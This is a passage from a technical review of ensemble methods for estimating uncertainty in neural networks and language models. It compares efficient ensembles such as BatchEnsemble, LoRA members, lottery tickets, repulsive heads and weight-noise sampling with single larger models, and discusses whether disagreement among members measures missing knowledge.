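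The method also worked on a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, answering school science questions. A singular value ensemble of 16 had a calibration error of 3.8%, compared with 9.0% for a LoRA ensemble of five and 9.9% for an ordinary ensemble of three. A singular value ensemble of four, closer in size to the others, still had an error of only 5.8%. Here the gain did come from ensembling, because a single network with trained singular values had an error of 12.1%. All three kinds of ensemble were about 86% accurate.

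### BatchEnsemble

BatchEnsemble, introduced in 2020, also gives each member a small change to a shared weight matrix. Each member i has a number for every row and every column, collected in the vectors r_i and s_i, and multiplies each shared weight by the numbers for its row and column:

W_i = W ∘ r_i s_iᵀ,

where ∘ means multiplying matching entries. Unlike the two previous methods, it trains the shared matrix as well.

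Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues (2026), in *Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?*, compared BatchEnsemble with an ensemble of independently trained networks. They trained ResNet-18, a fairly small image network, on CIFAR-10 from random weights, and also tested it on heavily corrupted images and on photographs of house numbers, which are unfamiliar to a network trained on CIFAR-10. They measured disagreement with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which for a whole ensemble is equivalent to mutual information.

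| | One network | BatchEnsemble | Independent networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 94.1% | 93.8% | 95.2% |
| Calibration error | 3.4% | 3.2% | 0.7% |
| Calibration error, corrupted images | 32.3% | 30.8% | 20.6% |
| Detection score, house numbers | 89.3% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Disagreement, familiar images | none | 0.002 | 0.037 |
| Disagreement, corrupted images | none | 0.008 | 0.176 |
| Disagreement, house numbers | none | 0.010 | 0.277 |

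BatchEnsemble performed much like a single network in every test. In a smaller network trained on handwritten digits, its members had nearly identical weights and almost always gave the same answer, even on unfamiliar images.

To explain this, Zamyatin and colleagues prove that BatchEnsemble can reach only a vanishingly small part of the weight settings available to independent networks. That can't be the full explanation, because singular value ensembles have the same limitation and no more trainable parameters per member, yet they did better on DINO.

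The failure may also depend on the setting. On DINO, BatchEnsemble's detection score was close to the ordinary fine-tune ensemble's, although its calibration error reached 48.7% in a very short training run on pet breeds. Zamyatin and colleagues did not test pretrained networks or transformers, the type of network used in modern language models. They also note that BatchEnsemble's developers had better results with larger networks trained for longer. Their study still gives reason not to assume that a method produces diverse members just because it is designed to have several.

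### What raises diversity in POETS

*POETS* (Menet, Krause and Rahimi, 2026) uses LoRA members for a different purpose, to measure uncertainty in a search for good molecules, proteins or programs. A language model proposes candidates, receives a score for each, and learns from the scores. The search should include candidates whose scores are still uncertain, so the system needs an uncertainty measure that takes little enough computation to use throughout training.

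By default, their ensemble has 16 members that share one language model. Each member has its own LoRA addition to the final layer, which turns the model's internal features into probabilities for the next word. Training repeats these steps:

1. Choose a member at random to generate each candidate, and score the candidate.
2. For every member, draw a weight for that candidate from a Poisson distribution with mean 1. One member may ignore the candidate while another counts it twice.
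3. Update each member on its own weighted data, and update the shared model as well.

Each member's probabilities imply an estimate of each candidate's score. This estimate is β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, where π is the member's probability for the candidate, π_ref is a reference model's probability for it, and β is a fixed number. The variance of these estimates across members measures the ensemble's uncertainty.

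Menet and colleagues found three ways to increase diversity:

- **Higher LoRA rank.** Diversity rose consistently as they raised the rank from 16 to 256, and the best searches used ranks of 128 and 256.
- **Resampled data.** Diversity fell when they moved the random weights towards 1, which gives every member the same data.
- **Faster training of the additions.** They tried learning rates between 10 and 100 times that of the shared model. The best setting made members diverge quickly and then slowly converge.

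Performance improved little beyond eight members. For a model with 8 billion weights, 16 members added 7.7% to the running time.

Resampling helped POETS, whereas Gleave and Irving found that it made no significant difference. One possible reason is that POETS learns from small batches of new candidates, so dropping or doubling a candidate changes more. The diversity measure also differs. It compares probabilities for whole answers, and small differences at each word add up over a long answer. So although the best run came close to the maximum value after 5% of training, its members may not have learned very different things.

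More direct evidence comes from drug-design tasks with a molecule model of 47 million weights, where the correlation between the ensemble's variance and its squared error was between 0.47 and 0.50. Menet and colleagues call this "near-perfect" because individual squared errors vary at random even when the predicted variance is exactly right. If the errors are also normally distributed, the correlation cannot exceed 1/√3, or about 0.58.

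That result is encouraging, but it is hard to compare with Gleave and Irving's highest value of 0.36, which was a correlation between rankings on a different task. The ensemble had also generated the test molecules itself, so the result provides little evidence about inputs far from its training data.

POETS's other gains are in search and learning. In one test, it wrote rules for packing items into as few bins as possible. On problems larger than those in training, its rules needed 0.71% more bins than the reference value, compared with 1.01% for a standard training method without an ensemble. Menet and colleagues compared POETS with other search and training methods, but did not test whether independently trained members would have estimated uncertainty better.

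### Lottery-ticket ensembles

Members can also differ in which of the checkpoint's weights they use. Kobayashi, Kiyono and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Lottery Tickets Boost Ensemble from a Single Pretrained Model*, removed different weights from each copy of BERT. Their method builds on the lottery ticket hypothesis, according to which a large network contains smaller networks that can learn a task equally well. These smaller networks are called winning tickets. To make each member, the researchers took these steps:

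1. Fine-tune the full network on the task.
2. Remove the 10% of weights closest to zero.
3. Reset the remaining weights to their pretrained values.
4. Repeat until 30% of the weights are gone, then fine-tune what remains.

Different random seeds produced almost the same smaller network, with 99% overlap between the weights they kept. To make the members differ, the researchers added a penalty in step 1 that shrank a different random selection of weights for each member.

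They tested ensembles of five on two small language tasks, recognizing paraphrases and rating how similar two sentences are:

| | Paraphrase: one member | Paraphrase: ensemble | Similarity: one member | Similarity: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full networks | 83.48 | 84.34 | 88.35 | 89.04 |
| Full networks, each on a random 90% of the data | 82.87 | 84.19 | 88.17 | 88.84 |
| Winning tickets | 83.84 | 84.98 | 88.37 | 89.16 |
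| Winning tickets with random penalty | 83.53 | 85.05 | 88.49 | 89.35 |

On paraphrases, ensembling added 0.86 points for the full networks, 1.14 for the winning tickets and 1.52 for the winning tickets with the random penalty. Individual members stayed about as accurate as the full networks. The winning tickets also made more diverse predictions on all five measures that Kobayashi and colleagues tried, even without the penalty.

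On four other tasks, the smaller networks were less accurate than the full ones, and their ensembles often failed to improve on the ordinary ensemble. On a film-review sentiment task, for example, removing 20% of the weights raised the gain from ensembling from 0.55 to 0.81 points but lowered the members' accuracy by 0.29 points. The smaller networks' ensemble therefore scored 91.90, almost the same as the ordinary ensemble's 91.93. The main results measure accuracy and diversity, so they don't show whether the extra disagreement is a better sign of missing knowledge.

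### Output heads pushed apart

The ensemble that needs the least compute shares everything except the output layer. A frozen network processes each input once, and several output heads make predictions from its features. But if the heads are linear and are trained on the same features and data, their predictions tend to become alike even from different random starts, because the training loss for such a head has no separate minima.

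Steger, Knoll and colleagues (2024), in *Function Space Diversity for Uncertainty Prediction via Repulsive Last-Layer Ensembles*, added a force that pushes the heads' predictions apart. At each training step, they used one batch of labelled images and a second batch of unlabelled "repulsion samples". The labelled images pulled every head towards the right answers. On the repulsion samples, the method measured the similarity of heads i and j as

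k = exp(−‖f_i − f_j‖/ν),

where f_i and f_j are their predictions and ν sets the scale. The similarity is 1 when the predictions are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Each update moved the heads in the direction that reduced it.

The choice of repulsion samples matters because heads should agree on inputs they have learned about. Steger and colleagues used either images from another dataset or training images whose patches they had shuffled so that the original labels no longer applied.

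Their digit test included ambiguous digits, such as one that could be read as either of two numbers, and unfamiliar images of clothing and characters from other scripts. A good measure of epistemic uncertainty should be higher on the unfamiliar images than on the ambiguous digits.

| Method | Accuracy | Calibration error | Ambiguous against unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 80.0% | 2.8% | 76.1% |
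| Five networks trained from random weights | 83.3% | 5.0% | 93.9% |
| Ten heads, no repulsion | 83.5% | 1.0% | 96.2% |
| Ten heads, repelled on training images | 83.2% | 1.2% | 95.4% |
| Ten heads, repelled on shuffled patches | 83.5% | 1.0–1.1% | 97.7–99.1% |
| Ten heads, repelled on handwritten letters | 83.5% | 1.2% | 99.5% |

Ten ordinary heads already did better than five separate networks. Repulsion on suitable images added up to 3 points to the detection score but did not improve accuracy or calibration. A method without an ensemble did better still at this kind of detection, scoring 99.96%, by using one network's features to measure how densely training examples surround an input.

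The repulsive heads disagree on unfamiliar inputs because Steger and colleagues trained them to, which supports Young's point that engineers can set the amount of disagreement. The learned disagreement is useful because it carried over to kinds of images not among the repulsion samples. But it can work only where the frozen network's features distinguish familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones, since each head gives the same output for inputs with the same features.

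Gillis, Spadon and colleagues (2026), in *Covariance Last-Layer Ensembles*, tested whether restoring diversity improves detection of unfamiliar images. They gave each head a small internal layer and penalized correlations between the outputs of these layers. An existing approach makes the heads' weights perpendicular instead, but heads with very different weights can still make nearly the same predictions. The researchers tested the penalty in ten-member ensembles on a small image network trained on five CIFAR-10 categories, with the other five categories and house numbers as the unfamiliar images.

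| Method | Variance (thousandths) | Calibration error | Detection: other categories | Detection: house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | none | 11.9% | 62.3% | 72.3% |
| Heads with perpendicular weights | 0.05 | 13.5% | 64.4% | 67.9% |
| Heads with correlation penalty | 9.3 | 9.0% | 59.1% | 60.5% |
| Separately trained networks | 22.1 | 3.5% | 66.6% | 67.2% |

The penalty raised variance about 170-fold and improved calibration, but it made detection worse on both kinds of unfamiliar image. On handwritten digits, heads with the penalty had twice the variance of separately trained networks and were no better at detection. So heads that disagree as much as independent networks may not disagree as usefully.

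The results were better with a stronger frozen network, a ResNet-18 with 94% accuracy. The penalty raised its two detection scores from 84.3% to 85.8% and from 89.2% to 91.2%. However, using the original network's highest predicted probability scored 85.9% and 90.9%, so the 32 heads did about as well as the original network alone. A penalty eight times as strong lowered the ensemble's scores to 76.5% and 83.3%.

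Gillis and colleagues conclude that extra diversity helps detection only when the frozen features are good. The penalty also lost its advantage when they applied it to features from DistilBERT, a small pretrained language model.

### Sampling weights around the checkpoint

The last approach needs no gradient-based training at all. Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, found that many settings of the weights close to a large pretrained model's own are better than the original at particular tasks. They call such a neighbourhood a thicket. Their method, RandOpt, makes use of it in three steps:

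1. Make several thousand copies of the model and add small random noise to all the weights of each copy.
2. Score every copy on a small set of task examples and keep the best, typically 50.
3. Give each new question to all the copies that remain, and choose the most common answer.

On most tasks, RandOpt matched or beat standard training methods with the same training budget, on models with 0.5 to 8 billion weights. But in that comparison, models trained with the standard methods often gave only one answer per question, and voting over several answers improved their results too. On a number puzzle, RandOpt reached 70% with 2,000 copies of a 7-billion-weight model, while three standard methods reached about 79% with 50 votes each.

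Some of the gain also came from better formatting. In one test on school mathematics, RandOpt answered 86.7% of questions correctly. In 19.0% of cases the original model had found the right answer but written it in the wrong format, and in 12.3% RandOpt corrected a wrong answer.

Gan and Isola measured diversity by ranking 500 noisy copies on each of seven tasks, including mathematics, programming, chemistry and story writing. Their measure is 1 minus the average correlation between the rankings for different tasks, so it is near 1 if a copy's rank on one task does not predict its rank on another. Diversity rose with model size, which at first seems to contradict the claim that disagreement collapses as models grow.

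However, the two claims concern different quantities. Noise may make one copy better at mathematics and another better at chemistry. But RandOpt keeps only copies that do well on the same task, and these copies may make the same mistakes on it. Voting among 50 copies was much more accurate than using the best one, so their mistakes must differ somewhat. The paper's main experiments do not test calibration or the detection of unfamiliar inputs.

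In a small experiment in the same paper, Gan and Isola trained simple networks to continue curves. After pretraining on several kinds of curve, copies with noise added to their weights continued a line in many ways, which resembled the curves in the pretraining data. When the pretraining data contained only straight lines, the noisy copies made nearly the same predictions. The diversity of models near a checkpoint therefore seems to depend on the diversity of its pretraining data, and sampling nearby weights may add little that those data lacked.

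### Whether this replaces separate pretraining

None of these studies compares its method with a pretrain ensemble. The "deep ensemble" that Turkoglu and colleagues used on DINO was a fine-tune ensemble, as was Kobayashi and colleagues' ensemble of full networks. The studies of output heads and BatchEnsemble used independent networks, but without pretraining. They show how an efficient ensemble compares with networks trained from separate random starts on a small task, but do not measure what a second large pretraining run would add.

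Beating an ordinary fine-tune ensemble may mean only that members vary more in how they adapt the same checkpoint. In the earlier example with five members, an error common to all pretraining runs contributed t² = 1, the variance between pretraining runs was u = 4, and the variance between fine-tuning runs was v = 1. Suppose a new method raises v to 5 and changes nothing else:

| | Variance among members | Squared error of the average |
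|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tune ensemble | 0.8 | 5.2 |
| Fine-tune ensemble with v = 5 | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Pretrain ensemble with v = 1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

The new ensemble disagrees exactly as much as the pretrain ensemble, but its squared error is three times as large because every member still has the checkpoint's error. To make members disagree more without making them individually worse, a method would have to reduce the error they share. The winning tickets apparently did this on two tasks, but the ensembles improved by less than one point.

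Besides improving accuracy, an ensemble can warn that a prediction may be wrong. A fine-tune ensemble could still do this well if its members disagree most on the inputs where their shared error is large. This is plausible because, when a checkpoint represents an input poorly, small differences in fine-tuning may be enough to change the answer. The singular value ensemble fits this pattern, since its disagreement was 3.4 times as high on unfamiliar images as on familiar ones.

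But those unfamiliar images came from CIFAR-10, which shows ordinary things such as dogs and aeroplanes. They were missing from the fine-tuning data, but the pretraining data probably included many similar images. A false association learned in pretraining is a harder case. Turkoglu and colleagues acknowledge that their ensemble members can inherit such errors, since the members only rescale directions the checkpoint already has. To test whether better fine-tuning can replace separate pretraining, researchers would need to find inputs that one pretrained model gets wrong and another gets right, then check whether members fine-tuned from the first model disagree on them.

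## The view that one larger model can replace an ensemble

Abe and colleagues asked whether ensembles are needed at all, since developers can improve a single network by making it wider or deeper. Earlier researchers had given two reasons to prefer an ensemble to an equally accurate single network. They expected disagreement among members to reveal uncertainty that one network cannot express, and they expected diversity to protect accuracy under distribution shift. Abe and colleagues tested both ideas on image classifiers and found that a suitable single network provided the same benefits.

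A single prediction of 0.5 can mean either that the outcome is random or that the model lacks knowledge. Disagreement between ensemble members can sometimes distinguish the two, but researchers dispute whether, in real ensembles, it adds much to the uncertainty already expressed in each member's prediction.

### Variance and the Brier score

Abe and colleagues measure the uncertainty of a prediction p as

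U(p) = 1 − Σ pᵢ²,

where pᵢ is the probability of answer i. This is the chance that two answers drawn at random from the prediction would differ. It is zero when one answer has all the probability.

For any one answer, the variance across members is the average of the squared probabilities minus the square of the average probability. Adding this up over all the answers gives

Var = mean(Σ pᵢ²) − Σ p̄ᵢ²,

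where p̄ is the pooled prediction and the mean is over members. Rearranging, and subtracting each sum of squares from 1, gives

U(p̄) = Var + mean U(p).

The ensemble's uncertainty is therefore its variance plus the average uncertainty of its members. Mutual information splits entropy in the same way.

The variance also has a second meaning, which involves the Brier score. This score is the squared distance between a prediction and the right answer:

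B(p, y) = Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the others. A perfect prediction scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 2. Multiplying out the squares gives Σ pᵢ² − 2p_right + 1. Pooling leaves the average of the last two terms unchanged, so only the sum of squares differs between the members' average score and the pooled prediction's score. Hence

mean B(p, y) − B(p̄, y) = Var.

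Averaging improves the Brier score by exactly the variance. This is Krogh and Vedelsby's rule applied to probabilities. The equation in the paper's main text has the two scores in the wrong order, which would make the variance negative, but the last line of the derivation in its appendix has the right sign.

The three members from the earlier example show both results. Suppose that the right answer is "yes":

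| Probability of "yes" | Uncertainty U | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 1.62 |
| Average of the three rows above | 0.287 | 0.713 |
| Pooled prediction, 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Pooling raises the uncertainty and lowers the Brier score by the same amount, 0.213. This is the variance summed over "yes" and "no", so it is twice the 0.107 in the earlier table, which covers only "yes". The Brier score would fall by the same amount if the right answer were "no", because the variance does not depend on the right answer.

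### Disagreement on familiar and shifted images

For the first test, Abe and colleagues used ten ensembles of five networks trained on CIFAR-10 and three ensembles trained on ImageNet. Each ensemble's members had the same design but differed in their random starting weights and the order of the data. The shifted images included CINIC-10, which has the same ten categories as CIFAR-10 but takes many of its images from another source, and ImageNetV2, a new set of images collected using the original ImageNet procedure.

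Members disagreed more on the shifted images, as earlier studies had found. But each member was also less certain on those images, so the researchers compared familiar and shifted images on which the members had the same average uncertainty. Disagreement was then almost equal. In the paper's main examples, it was about 1% higher on the shifted images.

Most of the other differences were a few percent or not statistically significant. There were exceptions among artificially corrupted images, such as a sizeable increase in disagreement for one network design under heavy random noise. These exceptions followed no consistent pattern across networks, and Abe and colleagues gave more weight to the naturally collected images.

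Abe and colleagues also ran the test on a Gaussian process, a model whose Bayesian uncertainty can be calculated exactly. They fitted it to 25 points between 0 and 5, then used it to make predictions between −5 and 0. The uncertainty due to missing data (epistemic) was much higher in the new region, even where the uncertainty due to noise (aleatoric) was the same. The network ensembles did not show this pattern, so the researchers advise caution about treating disagreement between members as epistemic uncertainty and the members' average uncertainty as aleatoric.

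Their result suggests that a single network's confidence already contains most of the information about whether a shift has occurred. However, the test compares familiar images with shifted ones, not right answers with wrong ones. Among images with the same average uncertainty, the members could still disagree more on those the ensemble gets wrong.

*Am I Confused or Is This Confusing?* (2025) used deep ensembles to forecast the El Niño–Southern Oscillation, a recurring change in the climate of the tropical Pacific. As conditions moved away from the training data, the members' own estimates of uncertainty became less reliable and the benefit of ensembling grew. Those estimates reflected the shift only where disagreement between members had also risen substantially, mostly in forecasts up to six months ahead. These results contradict the idea that disagreement is always redundant, but they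 do not show whether a larger network would have estimated its own uncertainty better.

### Four small networks against one wide network

The second test compared an ensemble of four ResNet-18s with one WideResNet-18-4, a similar network with layers four times as wide. Their Brier scores were practically equal, at 0.084 on CIFAR-10 and 0.210 on CIFAR-10.1, a newly collected version of the CIFAR-10 test set.

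Equal average gains could come from different images, so Abe and colleagues calculated how much the ensemble and the wide network each changed the Brier score of a single ResNet-18 on each image. The correlation between the two changes was 0.81 on the familiar images and 0.76 on the shifted ones, so the wide network and the ensemble tended to help on the same images. Since variance equals the expected gain from averaging, the researchers conclude that disagreement can be used to estimate how much a larger network would improve the prediction.

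These correlations are less striking than they look, because both changes subtract the same network's score. If a single ResNet-18 does unusually badly on an image, almost any other good classifier will improve on it. Even if the three scores on each image were unrelated and equally variable, the correlation between the two changes would be 0.5. To control for this, Abe and colleagues also compared equally good ensembles with each other, and equally good single networks with each other. The ensemble and the wide network resembled each other about as much as these pairs did.

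A correlation of 0.81 also leaves about a third of the variation in one set of gains unexplained by the other. In a second comparison, Abe and colleagues compared the same wide network with an ensemble of VGG-11 networks, an older design. The correlations were lower, at 0.62 on CIFAR-10 and 0.61 on CINIC-10, although the overall scores were again well matched.

Dern, Cunningham and Pleiss (2024), in *Theoretical Limitations of Ensembles in the Age of Overparameterization*, explain why ensembling and using a larger model might have the same effect. (Cunningham and Pleiss also worked on the image experiments.) They study random-feature models, which calculate D fixed random features of an input and learn only their weights. D is larger than the number of training examples, N, so each model can fit all the examples exactly.

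Dern and colleagues prove that the average of infinitely many such models makes the same prediction on every input as one model with infinitely many features. It follows that

Var(x) = E[(h(x) − h_∞(x))²],

where h is a random member and h_∞ is the infinitely wide model. The variance among members is the expected squared change in the prediction if a member's width increased without limit.

This need not conflict with reading variance as missing knowledge. If the features follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes

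Var(x) = r²(x) ‖h_∞‖² / (D − N − 1).

Here ‖h_∞‖² measures the size of the infinitely wide function, and r²(x) is a Gaussian process's uncertainty at x after seeing the training inputs. Disagreement would then be highest where the Gaussian process is most uncertain. But Dern and colleagues found that, with more realistic features, disagreement could differ greatly from Gaussian-process uncertainty across inputs.

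The size of the disagreement is hard to interpret even in the favourable case. When D is much larger than N, doubling the number of features roughly halves the variance, even though the members have seen no new data. An engineer who saw that large members disagreed less than small ones might wrongly conclude that the large ones had less to learn.

The equivalence also holds approximately for finite models. An ensemble of M models with D features each had nearly the same error as one model with MD features, and small neural networks trained on house prices behaved similarly. But random-feature models do not learn their features, so the theorem is only a guide to deep networks. It also assumes that ensemble members draw their features independently, and members fine-tuned from one checkpoint do not.

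### Effective robustness

The other supposed advantage of ensembles was better performance under distribution shift. Ensembles usually perform better than their members on shifted data, but almost any network that performs better on familiar data also performs better on shifted data. Taori and colleagues had introduced effective robustness in 2020 to separate robustness to shift from generally better performance. Researchers plot the error of many single networks on familiar data against their error on shifted data. The points tend to lie near a line, and a model is effectively robust if its error on shifted data is lower than the line predicts from its error on familiar data.

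For example, suppose single networks with 10% error on familiar images have 30% error on shifted ones, and those with 5% error on familiar images have 20% on shifted ones. An ensemble of networks from the first group might have 5% error on familiar images and 20% on shifted ones. It would make a third fewer mistakes on shifted images than its members, but it would not be effectively robust, because a single network with 5% error on familiar images would do just as well.

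Abe and colleagues plotted their own networks together with 137 existing CIFAR-10 networks and 78 existing ImageNet networks. The ensembles fell on the same line as the single networks. For both ensembles and single networks, a straight-line fit to ImageNet error explained over 99% of the variation in error on ImageNetV2, the shifted test set. They found the same overlap for the Brier score, the log loss (which penalizes a low probability on the right answer) and a squared measure of calibration error.

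They then tried ensembles of networks with different architectures, sorting the networks into groups with similar accuracy and drawing four at random from a group. These ensembles also fell on the line, as did single networks built to imitate ensembles, including BatchEnsemble. The main exception was ordinary calibration error on CIFAR-10.1, where ensembles did somewhat better than single networks with the same error on familiar images. This did not happen on the other two pairs of datasets.

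The line may exist because networks that get better at classifying the familiar images also learn more that carries over to the shifted ones. Averaging several networks would then move an ensemble along the line but not above it. But each point on the plot is an average over a whole test set, so two models at the same point can make mistakes on different images, and one model's confidence may be a better guide to which of its predictions are wrong.

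### Forcing large networks to disagree

If diversity is valuable, rewarding it in training should improve an ensemble. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested this with 574 ensembles on four image datasets. They added a term to the training loss that rewarded or penalized disagreement between members, measured in four ways.

The effect depended on the size of the members. Rewarding disagreement improved 73% of the ensembles of small networks. It made 61% of the ensembles of large networks worse and had no significant effect on another 29%. Penalizing disagreement hurt more than half of the small-network ensembles, but 74% of the large-network ensembles did as well or better with the penalty. On ImageNet, with three ResNet-18s, the results were:

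| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Strong reward for disagreement | 70.16% |
| Moderate reward | 71.10% |
| No reward or penalty | 71.49% |
| Mild penalty | 71.37% |

"Large" here includes the ResNet-18, which is tiny by current standards, because it already gives most images the right answer with high confidence. If four members each give the right answer a probability of 0.99, they can disagree more only if at least one lowers that probability. If one falls to 0.59, the pooled probability falls to 0.89. Abe and colleagues found that an ordinary ensemble would have correctly classified most of the images that the reward affected most.

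Ensembles that predict a number are different, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Rewarding disagreement among members could improve these ensembles even when the networks were large, which supports this explanation.

The same paper also tested diversity that does not make the members worse, by forming more than 1,000 ensembles from a pool of 304 trained networks. When the members were equally good, mixing architectures gave slightly better results than using a single architecture. Choosing better members helped far more, even though those members agreed with each other more. The best ensembles had very little diversity, including on CINIC-10 and corrupted versions of ImageNet. Random forests, which are ensembles of simple decision trees, instead did best when their members were most diverse.

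These findings suggest that members of a fine-tuned ensemble may disagree less partly because pretraining has made them all correct, which is not a defect. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Sadrtdinov and colleagues found less disagreement when members started from one checkpoint, even after allowing for their error rates.

The results also do not rule out more selective methods. The reward in this experiment applied to labelled training images, which large networks mostly classify correctly. Steger and colleagues instead trained output heads to differ on unfamiliar images, which improved detection without reducing accuracy.

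### Larger pretrained models

The experiments so far in this section used networks trained from random weights. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) compared ensembling pretrained models with using larger ones. Its image models had 22 million, 87 million and 325 million weights, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Its reliability score combined 139 measures of accuracy, uncertainty and adaptation to new data, many of them under distribution shift.

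Ensembling improved the score at every model size. But a single model one size larger tended to score higher than four copies of the smaller model, with about the same total computation. This may be different at other scales.

The researchers also found that image models with lower loss on the pretraining data had higher reliability scores, with a correlation of −0.98. The correlation was weaker for the uncertainty measures alone, at −0.76. Improving a single model therefore seems to improve most kinds of reliability, but it improves performance on the uncertainty measures less dependably.

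The language models in the study were an exception to the rule that larger models do better. A 250-million-weight model with BatchEnsemble and a modified output layer was better calibrated on average than an ordinary model with 880 million weights. The modified layer was designed to raise uncertainty on inputs far from the training data, so it may explain much of the difference. Zamyatin and colleagues found that BatchEnsemble behaved almost like a single network in their tests, which is another reason to doubt that diversity was responsible.

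Tran and colleagues found that ordinary ensembles did better on ImageNet when the members had differed during pretraining as well as fine-tuning. So a larger model may be a better use of computation than four smaller ones, even though an ensemble from one checkpoint is worse than an ensemble from several.

### Whether one model flags the same inputs

In their main experiments, Abe and colleagues trained ensemble members from separate random starts rather than fine-tuning them from a shared checkpoint. It is not obvious whether this difference strengthens or weakens the case for a single larger model. Their members were probably more diverse than those of a fine-tuned ensemble, so if one larger network can match them, it should match a fine-tuned ensemble more easily.

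However, if there is only one pretrained model, its errors can't be found by comparing it with a model from a second pretraining run. Dern and colleagues' theorem suggests that extra width reduces errors from random starting weights, but extra width would not supply facts missing from the pretraining data.

A more serious gap in the argument is that two systems with equal average performance may not be equally good at flagging their mistakes. Suppose two systems each answer 1,000 questions and make 50 mistakes, and a person can check the 100 answers in which each system has the lowest confidence. If those answers include 40 of the first system's mistakes but only 20 of the second's, the first leaves 10 mistakes uncorrected and the second leaves 30. Of the evidence from Abe and colleagues, the correlation of 0.81 comes closest to settling this, but it concerns improvements in the Brier score,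 not the order in which a system would refer inputs to a person.

*Evaluating Prediction Uncertainty Estimates from BatchEnsemble* (2026) examined this ordering on tabular data. On two of its datasets under distribution shift, BatchEnsemble performed similarly to independently trained ensembles, so it does not fail everywhere. These methods differed most clearly from a single model when each made predictions only for the inputs it was most certain about. However, the single model was an ordinary baseline, and a larger one might have closed the gap.

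Better evidence comes from Zhou, Shelhamer and Pleiss (2025), in *Asymmetric Duos*, who paired a large pretrained image model with a much smaller one. The two had separate pretraining and separate fine-tuning. One possible pair has 89 million and 9 million weights, and the small model needs about a tenth of the large one's computation. The method combines their logits, the scores that a network converts into probabilities:

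f_duo(x) = T_large f_large(x) + T_small f_small(x).

The researchers chose the two weights, T_large and T_small, to minimize the loss on held-out data. The weights matter because a simple average could be much worse than the large model alone when the small model was weak.

Zhou and colleagues also tested a version that always kept the large model's answer and used the pair only to decide how much to trust it. This version could not correct the large model's mistakes, so any improvement had to come from better uncertainty estimates. It was significantly better than the large model at separating right answers from wrong ones. At a required accuracy of 98%, it could also answer a larger share of the images, with the rest referred to a person. The tests included ImageNetV2 and a shifted set of wildlife photographs.

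So a second model can contain information about the first model's mistakes even when it is smaller and less accurate. This is hard to reconcile with the strongest version of the case against ensembles, but it does not refute the weaker claim that using the extra computation for a larger model would help as much. Zhou and colleagues compared each pair with its own large model, and a single model with 10% to 20% more computation might have improved as much as the pair did. They also measured uncertainty by the pair's combined confidence, so they did not show that disagreement itself was useful. The two models differed in design and sometimes in pretraining data, and the experiment does not separate the effects of these differences from the effect of a second pretraining run.

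Abe and colleagues call ensembling a reliable way to improve a network on both familiar and shifted data, and they do not advise developers to abandon it. They also note that training one network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They object to assuming that an ensemble avoids the weaknesses of single networks under distribution shift, or that disagreement among its members reliably measures uncertainty when nobody has checked it against correct answers.

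## The view that disagreement misses ignorance however members are trained

Separate pretraining helps only if separately trained networks disagree on inputs they have learned little about. Several researchers have found that networks trained from different random weights, with no shared checkpoint, often agree on such inputs. On this view, a shared checkpoint may make the problem worse, but the basic mistake is to treat disagreement as a measure of ignorance.

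### Ensembles of ensembles

In *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, Andreas Kirsch divides independently trained models into groups and pools the predictions within each group, so that each group acts as one member of a larger ensemble. As the groups grow, every pooled prediction approaches the average over all the models that the training procedure could produce, so the groups come to agree.

The chain rule of information theory shows where the disagreement goes:

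I(Y; θ) = I(Y; E) + I(Y; θ | E),

where Y is the answer, θ is the individual model and E is the group. In words, the mutual information among all the models equals the disagreement between groups plus the average disagreement within them. Suppose four models give "yes" probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1:

| Grouping | Group predictions | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every model alone | 0.9, 0.9, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0 |
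| Similar models together | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.368 | 0 |
| Different models together | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 |

The pooled prediction of all four models is 0.5 in every row, and no model has learned anything new. Yet someone who compared only the groups in the last row would conclude that no knowledge was missing. With random grouping, pooling M models divides their variance by M but leaves their shared error unchanged.

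Kirsch tested this on 24 image networks trained independently on CIFAR-10, grouped in ways ranging from 24 single networks to two groups of 12. The networks were Wide-ResNets according to the text, but ResNet-50s according to one caption. As the groups grew, disagreement on photographs of house numbers shrank towards zero and became slightly worse at detecting these unfamiliar images, though the detection scores stayed in the high nineties.

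Larger groups also meant fewer groups, so the estimates of disagreement became noisier, which may explain part of the decline in detection. A small curve-fitting test kept the number of groups at ten while increasing their size from 1 to 64 networks, and disagreement still fell steadily. The same happened with random forests, so the effect is not specific to neural networks.

### Wide networks

Kirsch suggests that a single wide network may behave like one of these groups. Each layer adds up the outputs of many units, which could average out differences between parts of the network, much as pooling does between models. An ensemble of wide networks would then be an ensemble of ensembles, and its members would agree for the same reason.

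To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten networks on handwritten digits. The narrowest had two hidden layers, with 64 and 32 units, and the widest had 128 times as many units in each layer. The unfamiliar images showed clothing.

| Width | Accuracy | Mutual information, digits | Mutual information, clothing | Detection from mutual information | Detection from pooled entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
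| ×1 | 98.0% | 0.040 | 0.228 | 82.4% | 83.3% |
| ×4 | 98.6% | 0.023 | 0.192 | 84.0% | 84.5% |
| ×8 | 98.5% | 0.018 | 0.162 | 84.2% | 84.7% |
| ×32 | 98.7% | 0.011 | 0.110 | 84.7% | 85.1% |
| ×128 | 98.5% | 0.010 | 0.110 | 84.8% | 85.1% |

Disagreement on clothing fell by about half while accuracy hardly changed. This fits the hypothesis, but the fall is much smaller than simple averaging would produce. If a network 128 times as wide averaged 128 independent narrow networks, disagreement should drop to roughly 1/128 of its original level. The measured disagreement also stopped falling at a width of 32. If wide networks average over their parts, those parts must be far from independent. Kirsch acknowledges that other explanations could fit the results.

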